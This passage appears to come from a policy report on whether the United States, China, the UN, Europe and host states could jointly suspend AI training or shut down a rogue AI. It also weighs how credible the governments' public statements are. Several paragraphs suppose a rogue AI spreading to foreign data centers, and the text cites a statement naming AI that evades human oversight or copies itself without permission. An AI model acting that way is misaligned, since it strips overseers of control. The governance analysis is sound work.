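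In some emergencies, a warning might be enough. A host state that learned where a rogue AI was running would want to remove it for its own protection, as with the Emotet botnet, even if no treaty required it to. A warning is much less effective when the host profits from the system or doubts that it is dangerous, and it does not help bring about a suspension.

A duty to stop would also be easier to abuse. The United States cut off Anthropic's models in June without publicly explaining its reasons. If it could demand the same of a Chinese developer, China would suspect an attempt to damage a competitor and could make self-serving demands in return. The two governments, which have not yet agreed on what an incident is, would need a shared standard of evidence and a quick way to end a mistaken shutdown.

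Specialists don't expect them to go that far soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be near the limit of what the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

### Calls for restraint and the official replies

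Some of the pressure for a slowdown comes from people building AI. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" also called for restraint, and on September 23 Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI.

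The calls continued after the Shenzhen summit. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, published an essay on November 22 in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times more capable than they are. He urged researchers to leave the "default path." Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, went further and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027.

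The Trump administration first responded that companies were already free to be careful. "They can slow down anytime they want to," Bessent said in September, when he held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Each company can do so, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the others, which is the problem Amodei wanted coordination to solve. American competition law might also treat a private agreement among rivals to slow down as collusion, so the companies could need the government's permission to make one.

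Trump has refused to slow development, but he has not rejected every rule. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. Afterwards, Frudd reports, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, as long as these did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value." These statements are compatible if he wants a limited understanding with China and no international regulator. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, had taken the same position in September, when he wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance." A suspension of training would go beyond what either man accepts, since Trump also says that whoever wins in AI wins overall.

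Xi's public position sounds closer to the calls for restraint, but he did not propose that anyone slow down. At the White House in September, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. A government can support human control while building data centers as fast as it can. China also objected when the United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

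### How much the texts reveal about intentions

Governments can make statements of this kind without committing to anything, so the statements are weak evidence of what they would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials see a 50% chance that China would honor a joint suspension. Suppose also that China would certainly endorse human control of AI if it meant to honor the suspension, and would be 90% likely to endorse it if it meant to cheat. An endorsement should then raise the officials' estimate only to about 53%. In the illustrative model of two governments, without inspections, they would need an estimate of more than 71% to justify stopping.

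Actions that require a sacrifice are stronger evidence of a government's intentions than words. If an honest Chinese government were 80% likely to open a data center to foreign inspectors, and a dishonest one 20% likely, then opening one would raise the estimated probability that China is honest from 50% to 80%. Smaller steps would also help, such as passing a reporting law and staffing the channel around the clock, which would show that a government expected to use the channel. By the same reasoning, China can learn more about American priorities from the chip rules than from the word "guardrails."

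The texts show what both governments were willing to defend in public. Where the American and Chinese texts match almost exactly, as on the incident channel, officials probably negotiated the wording line by line. Vague wording is harder to interpret because it may hide a disagreement or just reflect a lack of time.

Governments can also agree to more than they publish. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy privately assured the Soviet Union that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, and the public did not learn of this for years. Trump and Xi may have told each other more about AI than their officials have disclosed. But a suspension could not depend on a secret promise for long, because thousands of engineers and several companies would have to carry it out.

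### The United Nations, Europe and the host states

A shutdown that depended on more than two countries would need a wider forum. The obvious candidate is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the General Assembly established the Dialogue by resolution after a commitment in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. Governments can talk there, and the General Assembly can recommend measures to its members, but it cannot order a country to shut down a data center.

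The UN Security Council could legally require every UN member to act if it found that a rogue AI threatened international peace. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council would be about as easy to block as the Executive Council in the MIRI draft. It might still be useful in an emergency that frightened both countries, because one resolution would give dozens of host states a legal reason to act at the same time.

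China is more open to the wider approach. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice in the discussion, while the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a July conference in Shanghai. These partnerships could give China friendly governments to call in a crisis. They could also make a joint shutdown harder if the partners came to depend on Chinese models and China did not want to switch those models off.

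The European Union prefers binding rules, and in September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, as did Britain and the United States. The treaty would require each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could meet this duty by making the assessment and deciding to ban nothing. The treaty also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

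Britain has been more willing to discuss AI's dangers than to accept obligations. At its Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the United States, China and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which China and the EU signed. The British government complained that the Paris text was unclear on global governance and contained too little on national security. It has also declined to give itself a special domestic shutdown power, so it could more easily offer other governments tests and advice than guarantee a response.

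The states that host foreign data centers have said least about shutting them down, although the response to an emergency might depend on those states. Singapore, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the 27 countries that signed a ministerial statement at Seoul in 2024. The statement described a model's ability to evade human oversight, or to copy itself without permission, as a possible source of severe risk. The signatories agreed to work on common risk thresholds but did not promise to act if a system crossed one. Malaysia, Thailand, Brazil and China did not sign.

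The American chip rule of November 16 applies to several of these countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exports of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a US license, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

Threatening to withhold chips is a poor substitute for having an agreed contact. The US-China Dialogue's incident channel would connect only those two governments. If a rogue AI spread from an American laboratory to a locally owned data center in Malaysia, American officials would first have to find the right Malaysian ministry.
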